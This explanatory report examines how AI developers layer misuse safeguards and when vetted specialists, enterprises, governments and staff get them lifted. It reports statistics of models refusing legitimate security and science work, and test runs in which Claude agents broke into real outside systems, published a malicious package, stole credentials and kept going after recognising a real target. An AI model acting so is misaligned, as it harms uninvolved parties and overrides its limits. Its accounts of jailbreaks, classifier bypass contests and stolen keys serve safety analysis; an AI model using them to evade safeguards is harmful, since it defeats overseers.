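# Why the most privileged AI customers and internal users often have the weakest safeguards

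## The layers of protection around a model and who can be exempted from them

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, use several safeguards at once to prevent misuse. They check who the customer is, train the model to decline harmful requests, run separate systems that screen inputs and outputs, and keep records of use for later review. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and justifies it by noting that each technique has limitations.

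Developers give some customers, partners and employees access or settings that the public cannot have, often with one or more safeguards switched off. A privileged client is a party with such access or settings, and an exemption is the setting, contract term or practice that switches a safeguard off. How much an exemption matters depends on what the missing safeguard was meant to catch.

### One request, layer by layer

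A working exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software, such as a web server, to break into the machine running it. A company's security team might ask a model to write one to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker who wants to break into someone else's machine could make the same request in exactly the same words.

A request arrives through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Either way it comes from an account, which the developer can check before anything else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists identity verification, tiers of access and obstacles to opening many accounts among the usual measures. Only account checks can distinguish a security team from an attacker when both send the same request. The developer can also use them to decide how strict the later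 safeguards should be. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's Astra model, accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

But an identity check does not reveal what a verified person will ask for next month, and a thief who steals the login gets the same trusted access. Business customers are also difficult because a company that builds an app on the API may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for programmers, recommends but does not require that such companies send a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole business.

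The next layer is the input classifier. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them. It may be a general language model instructed to look for harmful content, a smaller model trained only for that task, or a "probe", a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. Probes cost the least to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Flagged requests aren't always refused. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent them to an older, less capable model and told the user so. Anthropic can also insert extra instructions that steer the answer, as its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes.

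A classifier is separate from the main model, so a trick that gets the model to cooperate may fail against the classifier, and the developer can adjust the classifier without changing the model. However, classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI describing filters for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. A classifier that judges one message at a time can also miss a harmful task that the user has split into harmless-looking parts.

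If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it. Developers instil this behaviour through further training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and good refusals, then reward the responses that people or other AI systems rate highest. Refusals can cover any subject included in that training, even the many that no classifier screens. Because the behaviour is part of the model, it works even where no other system is running.

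Refusals do not remove the model's underlying knowledge. A prompt worded to get around them, known as a jailbreak, can still draw it out, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals altogether. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

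An output classifier then screens the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. It can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question, which checking only the question cannot do. When OpenAI suspects a user, it may hold back the text until extra checks finish, and the user receives nothing if the answer fails them.

Multiplying the miss rates of these layers would overstate their combined protection, because the layers tend to miss the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that each caught requests the model would refuse anyway more often than requests the model would answer. For the classifiers that read only the text, the difference was a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

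The product built around a model also limits what it can do. Most products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. They also restrict the model's use of tools, for example by running its code only in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with little or no network access, or by requiring a person's approval before the model changes anything. API customers set many of these instructions and limits themselves.

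Tool limits matter most when the model works as an agent on a long task with little supervision, because they also guard against harm that no user asked for. For example, they are meant to stop an agent that is testing the security team's exploit in a sandbox from trying it on a neighbouring machine. OpenAI has added classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions during such tasks and stop activity that looks unauthorised.

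These protections all act while a request is being processed, but stored logs let the developer look back afterward. If an attacker collects an exploit in twenty harmless pieces, over a week and from three accounts, the developer can detect it only by comparing the pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts. Logs also help detect stolen logins, because a thief rarely uses an account the way its owner did. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, so it has no such record to review.

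Abuse monitoring is the examination of a model's traffic for misuse, by people or software. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says that classifiers score the content of requests and answers, and algorithms then look for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model reviews a sample of what they flag, and an employee may look at cases that the automated review cannot settle. Anthropic uses a related method for agents and cybersecurity. It summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose an influence campaign whose individual messages look ordinary.

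Human reviewers can judge ambiguous requests better, but they are slow, and customers with confidential data do not want strangers reading it. Review also tends to come late. Under the procedure in OpenAI's guide, an organisation whose requests repeatedly cross a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. Cutting off access can stop the model from providing more exploits, but the organisation keeps any it already has.

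### Five kinds of privileged client

Vetted specialists are people, chiefly security researchers and biologists, whose legitimate work looks like misuse. Developers offer them vetted access, usually under the name "trusted access", which gives approved people or organisations a model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI, for instance, offers approved security teams reduced refusals, meaning the model declines fewer requests in a sensitive field.

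Large enterprises mostly want confidentiality. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold data that they may have no right to let a supplier store or read. They also have bargaining power. On Azure, every customer can adjust how strict the content filters are, but only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply to turn off the filters or the abuse monitoring.

Governments buy models, test them and sometimes decide who else may have them. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the few testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring might be more appropriate for classified work.

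Customers who use older models and integrations may lack newer safeguards even if nobody decided to trust them. An integration is the software a customer has built around a particular model or version of a service. New safeguards tend to arrive with new models, and older models may keep working as before. Sometimes the developer chooses this by letting existing customers keep their old terms after the rules change for new customers, which is called grandfathering. In other cases, nobody has got around to updating the older systems.

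The last group is the developer's own staff and, increasingly, automated agents that run on its computers with its credentials. They use models for research, coding and evaluation. Some of this work requires weaker safeguards, because nobody can measure what a model is capable of while another system blocks its answers. For example, OpenAI ran some of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without the public product's protections.

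The usual pattern, with many exceptions, looks like this:

| Layer | Vetted specialists | Large enterprises | Governments | Holders of older models or integrations | Developer's staff and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Stricter | Stricter for those seeking an exemption | Developer approves access | Often unchanged | Internal access controls instead |
| Input and output classifiers | Off or relaxed in the approved field | On by default; some may turn them off | Relaxed for some | Newer ones may be missing | Off for some tests |
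| Trained refusals | Reduced in the approved field | Usually unchanged | Reduced for some | As trained at release | Sometimes reduced for tests |
| Product instructions and tool limits | Mostly unchanged | Customer sets many of its own | Varies | As the customer built them | Isolation, which varies with the task |
| Stored logs | Usually kept | Off, or moved to the customer | May be off for classified work | Depends on the contract | Usually kept |
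| Automated and human review | Stays on | Human review often off or moved to the customer | Lighter for classified work | Newer checks may be missing | Automated review of agents' work |

A vetted specialist is exempt from content blocks but still has their use logged, while a bank is often exempt from logging but still subject to the content blocks. In its June 2026 launch announcement, for example, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity blocks for approved defenders but required 30 days of data storage for everyone using a model of that class, including those defenders. Large enterprises objected to the storage, and Anthropic has since designed a version for them that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. One organisation can hold both kinds of exemption, but at OpenAI it has to apply for them separately, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

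The column for staff and agents suggests that not every safeguard is weaker for insiders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation for Astra inside the company, monitoring of everything its agents do, including their written reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI based its monitoring of Astra's public users on the system it already ran internally.

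### What "weaker" can mean

A developer can remove a layer of protection without replacing it. When Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing that customer's prompts for human review and stops the review itself. Automated checks may continue, but they were already in place before the exemption and do not make up for the loss of human review. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without it.

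A developer can also replace a layer with a different safeguard. Security engineers call this a compensating control, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as one that an organisation uses in place of a baseline control and that gives "equivalent or comparable protection". That standard is hard to meet. For example, individuals who want reduced refusals from OpenAI must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it much harder for a thief to use the account, but it doesn't stop a verified researcher from using the model to attack someone, which a refusal might have prevented. Whether these checks make up for the reduced refusals depends on which danger is larger and whether anyone still examines the logs.

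The remaining possibility is that the layer never applied to the client. Anthropic notes, in the small print under a chart, that its older model Claude Opus 4.6 has no cybersecurity safeguards that block requests. No customer had to ask for an exemption or offer anything in return. Gaps like this are easy to overlook because there is no approval form and no date on which someone switched a safeguard off. They can also matter less than they seem to, since older models are usually less capable.

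If left unaddressed, gaps of all three kinds add up to what might be called safety debt, the work needed to bring a system's safeguards up to the level its safety claims require. A removed filter or missing classifier may add a lot to this debt, even if the client is a bank with an excellent reputation, while a replacement safeguard that works adds little, even if the client sees far fewer refusals than the public does. The common complaint that the most trusted customers have the weakest safeguards can therefore be true of one layer and false of another for the same customer, so it has to be tested separately for each layer and each kind of customer.

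## Why developers grant exemptions, and when the reasoning fails

Developers lift safeguards for some users for several reasons. Safeguards obstruct experts whose lawful work resembles misuse. Some customers have legal duties of confidentiality, and large customers can bargain for exemptions. Testers cannot measure what a model can do while safeguards block its answers, and a developer's own researchers want to work quickly. Each reason supports only some exemptions. A bank's duty to protect its clients' files, for example, is no reason to let a model write exploits for the bank.

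### Lawful work that looks like misuse

False positives, cases where a safeguard flags harmless material as harmful, are rare in everyday use. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a safety classifier on ordinary prompts such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. On average, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.04% of one model's answers and 0.01% of another's. Anthropic reported at launch that even the deliberately cautious classifiers on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

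Specialists fare much worse. GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of the harmless science questions in a benchmark called *SciHazard* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8%. Sonnet refused a smaller share of the harmful ones, 54.5%. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical AI, two models acting as classifiers wrongly flagged 16% and 45% of 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Because XSTest is designed to provoke excessive refusals, doctors would probably see lower rates in practice.

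*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests made during a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals. They refused no requests about reading logs, but refused 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attacker finds them).

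Telling the model about the competition did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it mainly in riskier requests, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, because the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the mention from the refused requests and tried again. Newer models may behave differently, but they still cannot check such a claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. Three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from a cloud account and delete the logs, then complied when the same request had a different introduction. The wording of a request is therefore poor evidence of who is asking, which is why vetted access relies on account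 checks.

OpenAI began its vetted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 because restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work" (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Lawful work in biology can also look suspicious. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

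Better classifiers could make some of these exemptions unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. But this mostly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Cybersecurity specialists gained more, without needing an exemption, from Fable 5.1, which any user may ask to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. *Made with Fable 5.1* predicts that the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's coding tool will intervene about 60% less often per session.

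A safeguard can also flag a request without refusing it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences. When its developers tested it on 120 genes that call for caution but not refusal, it flagged all of them and refused none. Such precision takes work, as the EU's voluntary code for AI developers acknowledges in a passage reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Exempting a few hundred approved laboratories is quicker than building a safeguard this precise. Someone must also review the flagged requests, and some customers will not allow that.

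### Confidentiality and bargaining power

Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. Even to store the data with a new supplier, a customer must notify its own clients and update its contracts.

Confidentiality duties restrict who can read the data but still allow someone to check it, so they are a good reason to change who does the review and a poor reason to abolish it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the firms objected to the reviewer rather than to review itself. A bank, for example, can keep the logs itself and have its own cleared staff investigate whatever the developer's software flags.

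PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* recounts that Anthropic chose that arrangement after enterprise customers objected to its storage rule. Until the arrangement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Confidentiality alone doesn't explain this interim concession, since those customers could have stayed on older models for a few months. Commercial pressure probably played a part. The companies Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. They could also have switched to OpenAI, which The Stack reported had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

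A customer that switches AI suppliers needs the same notices, contracts and audits for the new supplier as for the old one, and may have to rewrite software that it built around a particular model. This weakens the customer's threat to leave, but it also makes the customer valuable to keep. A buyer has the most leverage before it adopts a model, because it can decline to use it.

A large contract does not make a customer safer to exempt. A small clinic has the same duty to its patients as a chain of hospitals, yet it is much less likely to be allowed to apply for an exemption on Azure. A better argument for favouring large organisations is that many have security staff who can take over the checks, but then the developer should ask about the staff rather than the size of the contract.

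### Measuring and building models

Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when its classifiers were on. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity blocks lifted for approved defenders, and Anthropic described it as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable 5, the public version, might have concluded that the model was harmless, and could not have worked out how strong its classifiers needed to be.

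Of the reasons for granting exemptions, the need to test without blocks is the hardest to dispute, but it justifies the narrowest exemption. It supports removing safeguards only during a test, in an environment where the model cannot reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

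The case for exempting internal research is weaker, though some of this research does need looser settings. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Fable 5's public safeguards block a narrow set of AI development tasks, such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines. AI companies' own engineers do this kind of work every day. A researcher may also want to skip a week-long review for an experiment that takes an afternoon.

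Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 illustrates the harm that haste can do. The company trains models in simulated tasks that reward success, and its staff were creating these tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for roughly a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to its models' later misbehaviour. A month's delay hurts a developer in a competitive industry, but much of the risk from a badly trained model falls on other people. The company is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

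### The expected-cost argument

The case for exempting experts can be put as a comparison of two costs. Suppose a classifier has flagged a request, and let *p* be the chance that the request is malicious. Let *H* be the harm from answering a malicious request, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a good one. Answering costs *pH* on average. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B*. A developer that wants the lower cost should block the request when

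*p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*).

As an invented example, if *B* is $50, roughly what it might cost a specialist to do a small task by hand, and *H* is $10 million, the threshold is about 5 in a million. The possible harm is so large that even a tiny chance of malice justifies a refusal.

To find *p*, the developer needs to know how often the client's requests are malicious and how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose 1 public request in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it flags 950 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones, so *p* is about 0.095%. The developer refuses more than a thousand harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. At $50 each, those refusals cost about $53,000, far less than $10 million, so blocking is right.

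Suppose only 1 in 100 million requests from a vetted security team is malicious, but the classifier flags half of the team's harmless requests because it works on exploits all day.

| Invented case | Share of requests that are malicious | Harmless requests flagged | Chance that a flagged request is malicious (*p*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 0.095% | Block |
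| Vetted team | 1 in 100 million | 50% | About 2 in 100 million | Answer |
| Vetted team with a stolen login | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | About 0.019% | Block |

For the vetted team, *p* is more than 200 times below the threshold, so the exemption is justified. If someone steals a login and 1 in 10,000 of the team's requests is then malicious, *p* rises to nearly 40 times the threshold, and blocking is justified again.

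The nuisance to experts doesn't justify the exemption by itself. If the security team had the same share of malicious requests as the public, *p* would be about 19 in a million even with half the team's harmless work flagged, which is still above the threshold. With these numbers, the exemption is justified only if fewer than about 1 in 380,000 of the team's requests are malicious, so the argument depends on how well the team is vetted.

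Linder and colleagues offer some support for this reasoning. They point out that helping defenders produces benefits that add up across many users, while a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. They also propose that developers consider how often legitimate users make a request, since an unusual request is more likely to be malicious. They leave a user's stated purpose out of their assessment because it is easy to fake.

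*H* and *B* should include only what the answer changes. If an attacker could find the same exploit with a search engine, answering adds little to *H*. When Anthropic sends a flagged request to a less capable model, the user may still get a usable answer, which lowers *B* and makes blocking easier to justify. Two other Anthropic practices raise *B*. Its classifiers check everything the model reads, so an analyst can trigger a block by opening a file that contains malware. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those stopped by the biology classifier.

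### Where the premises fail

The share of malicious requests can change without anyone noticing. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated enterprise logins. People can also bypass the vetting. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) repeats a source's claim that the group did not use it for hacking, but Anthropic's assessment of its approved partners could not have covered these users.

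OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) applies the company's secure sign-in rules to approved organisations as well as individuals. In the example, this helps keep the team's malicious share near 1 in 100 million.

A deeper limitation of vetting is that a client's AI agent, working alone for hours, may cause harm that nobody at the client wanted. In 2025 Anthropic said that before exempting a user from its classifiers, its staff examined whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. These criteria concern the people using the agent and don't cover what the agent might do on its own.

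That happened during tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had just revealed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, so Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment and employs most of Linder's co-authors.

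In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In four other runs, the older Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and did not stop when it recognised that the company was real.

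Nobody had malicious intentions, so a formula that counts only malicious requests would put the risk at zero. The developer also has to include the chance that an honest request leads the agent to do damage by itself. In the invented example, the vetted team's exemption stops being worthwhile once that chance passes about 5 in a million. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 43 in a million. The comparison is loose, since the models were instructed to break into things in these tests and the damage may have been far below $10 million. Still, a risk this size would matter much more than the team's honesty.

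Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the models did. A classifier meant to protect against bad users can therefore also protect against a badly behaved agent, and lifting it for a trustworthy user removes both protections. The developer can restore protection against the agent separately. After the incidents, and another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic asked outside testers to monitor agents continuously and stop any run that left its permitted scope. At the end of August it was still preparing similar guidance for other organisations that were already using Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity blocks.

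The potential harm also grows as models improve. Anthropic used to block only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, models with no training for the task outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need such predictions, and so might someone designing a dangerous virus.

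If *H* in the example rose from $10 million to about $2.6 billion, the exemption for the vetted team would become a mistake, even if every member stayed as honest as before. A better model is also more useful to defenders, and if *B* rose in proportion to *H*, the threshold wouldn't change. But there's no particular reason to expect *B* to keep pace with *H*, so developers should redo the calculation for each new model. Access sometimes carries over from one model to the next, though. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, everyone with access to the previous restricted model could upgrade to it.

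The most serious objection is that if an exemption goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people who did not agree to it. Economists call this an externality. The three organisations that Claude broke into were not parties to the tests and gained nothing from the arrangement. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

Suppose the developer and its customer would bear only a thousandth of the $10 million and ignored the rest. They would then treat *H* as $10,000, and their threshold would rise from 5 in a million to about 0.5%. They would keep the exemption for the team with the stolen login, where *p* is only 0.019%, and would even stop blocking the public. Developers do block the public, so they evidently give some weight to harm to others, whether out of conscience or fear of lawsuits and regulators. But an outsider cannot tell from a private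 contract how much weight they gave it.

Outsiders can also benefit from an exemption. A team that uses an unrestricted model to find and repair a flaw in a popular web server protects millions of people, a benefit that is missed if we count only the $50 the team saves. This is a good argument for exempting defenders of widely used software. The argument is much weaker for a company that wants its logs deleted, because the gain goes mainly to the company and its clients, while an attack through one of its accounts could harm anyone.

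The case for an exemption depends on the share of requests that are malicious, which the developer can estimate only by observing how the customer uses the model. A developer that stops blocking a customer's requests but still logs them can notice if that share rises and withdraw the exemption. If it also stops logging, and nobody on the customer's side takes over the monitoring, the developer has only the estimate it made when it approved the account.

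## Vetted specialists who get models with the blocks removed

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers that screened questions and answers for help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), users with a legitimate business need could be manually vetted by staff and then get access to models "whose output isn't restricted" by the classifiers.

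According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), only organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic could qualify for an exemption. An exemption applied to only some of the classifiers' actions. Anthropic kept monitoring the customer and could switch the classifiers back on if it found signs of misuse or use beyond the agreed purpose.

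Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the protections a model needs before release, required the company to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" whenever it relaxed safeguards for a trusted user. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it met this requirement, because the section on access controls in the Anthropic safeguards report is two sentences long and the company removed sensitive material from the published version.

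An exempt customer's model still had its trained refusals. But Anthropic acknowledged that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models of the time if no such classifier backed them up. Someone who gained access to an exempt account might therefore need only a jailbreak copied from the internet.

Getting past the classifiers took much more work. Anthropic ran a public contest against an earlier version of them, asking participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they took about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic scored answers by how many relevant details they contained. Jailbroken answers averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a version of the model trained to answer everything, partly because contestants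 moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

An exempt account could spare an attacker most of those 50 hours, so it becomes more tempting as the public safeguards improve. Anthropic considered that an attacker might win approval as a trusted customer or steal an approved customer's API key, the secret code that the customer's software sends with each request. It judged both unlikely because it vetted and monitored exempt customers and paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

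### One model, two configurations

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different classifiers. When the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the public version, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

These blocks were hard to get around. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

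Mythos 5 is the configuration for approved partners. Its first users were members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had been supplying the earlier Mythos Preview to cyber defenders and makers of critical software since April. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for them. Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so customers don't pay extra for the exemption, but they do need approval.

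Biologists were to get the reverse arrangement, with the biology and chemistry classifiers lifted and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Matching the exemption to the field makes sense, because proof that someone is a working virologist doesn't show that they should get help breaking into computers. But the product names obscure the difference. In one passage of the launch announcement, Anthropic described the biologists' version as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and in another as Mythos 5. Knowing that a customer "has Mythos 5" is therefore not enough to tell which blocks were removed.

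The scientific benefit could be large. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of protein design tools and asked it to find drug candidates without human help. The model chose where on each protein a drug should bind, ran the tools and recovered from its own failures. It found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins in the study. Anthropic's protein specialists also used the model to speed up parts of their own drug design work about tenfold.

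Anthropic planned to admit a few researchers from a range of life science organisations within weeks of the launch, and to expand the programme while it improved the public safeguards. Even after it improved the public biology classifier in August, professional virologists and toxicologists still needed an exemption to get the stronger model's answers.

In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 reduced the need for exemptions by letting any user search for vulnerabilities. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reorganised its vetted access in October, rebuilding its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers. A week earlier, according to the same article, Google had launched its Gemini 4 Argon model and given vetted defenders access first.

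### How OpenAI's Daybreak tiers work

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and announced plans to extend its vetted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A small hospital, for example, also needs to fix its software but would probably not be among 40 selected organisations.

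In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of its programme, now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, investigating a break-in or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red also covers attacks that the target's owner has authorised, such as penetration testing, in which a company asks specialists to break into its systems to find weak points.

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid ChatGPT account and must turn on a stricter sign-in mode, which disables passwords and text-message codes. They register at least one physical security key, then verify their identity. OpenAI may still reject them. An organisation may have to describe its security team and planned work, and identify the workspace it expects to use. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals may hold it as an exception. A large contract does not guarantee admission to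 either tier.

Approval alone does not change an expert's safeguards. An administrator must first enable Daybreak for chosen employees or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user must then turn on a switch, which is off by default. While it is off, an approved expert gets the same safeguards as everyone else. An employee who uses the same account to tidy a spreadsheet and to study malware can therefore turn on the exemption only for the malware work.

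With Blue, OpenAI removes the screening systems around certain general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red adds specialist models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Red customers need a further approval to use the newest, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) explains that OpenAI limited it to a small number of customers at first because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

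### Removing a classifier and retraining a model

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two tiers using an internal test from August 2026, giving the share of advanced security requests that each configuration completed. The requests included linking several exploits into one attack and bypassing login checks.

| Configuration | Difference from the public service | Requests completed |
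|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | None | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Screening systems removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol retrained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the screening raised the figure by half a percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol had learned in training to refuse such requests, and it kept refusing them without the screening. In one published example, a user asked for a tool that would extract protected data from a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in nearly the same words with and without the screening. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

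Blue and the screening could both still be useful despite this result. OpenAI built the test from advanced requests, while Blue exists for more ordinary defensive work that the screening sometimes blocks by mistake. The test also used plain requests, not attempts to trick the models. If a jailbreak defeats a model's trained refusals, a classifier may be the only remaining safeguard, and Blue users no longer face it. The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is what one would expect if the two layers mostly catch the same requests, as Karne found for other monitors.

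Anthropic's classifiers made a much larger difference, since Fable 5 made no progress in hacking tests with them on and excelled at cybersecurity without them. The two companies ran different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a customer gains little from having a classifier lifted if the model would refuse anyway, but nearly everything if the developer relies on the classifier for most refusals. Customers whose contracts have the same exemption, "cyber safeguards removed", could therefore get very different amounts of help.

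The jump from 2.0% to 95.0% came mainly from retraining the model to refuse less, rather than from making it more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. But OpenAI found that Sol did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 steps. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to the specialist model's shorter reports. OpenAI rated both models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below its top rating, "Critical". The comparison between the two specialist models is harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed the underlying model as well as the training.

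A developer can also reverse a classifier exemption more easily than it can restore refusals removed by retraining. Because a classifier is a separate system, Anthropic can switch it back on for one customer without changing the model. A retrained model refuses less for everyone who uses it, including anyone who steals it. The developer can add classifiers around that model or cut off the customer, but it can restore the refusals only by moving the customer to another model.

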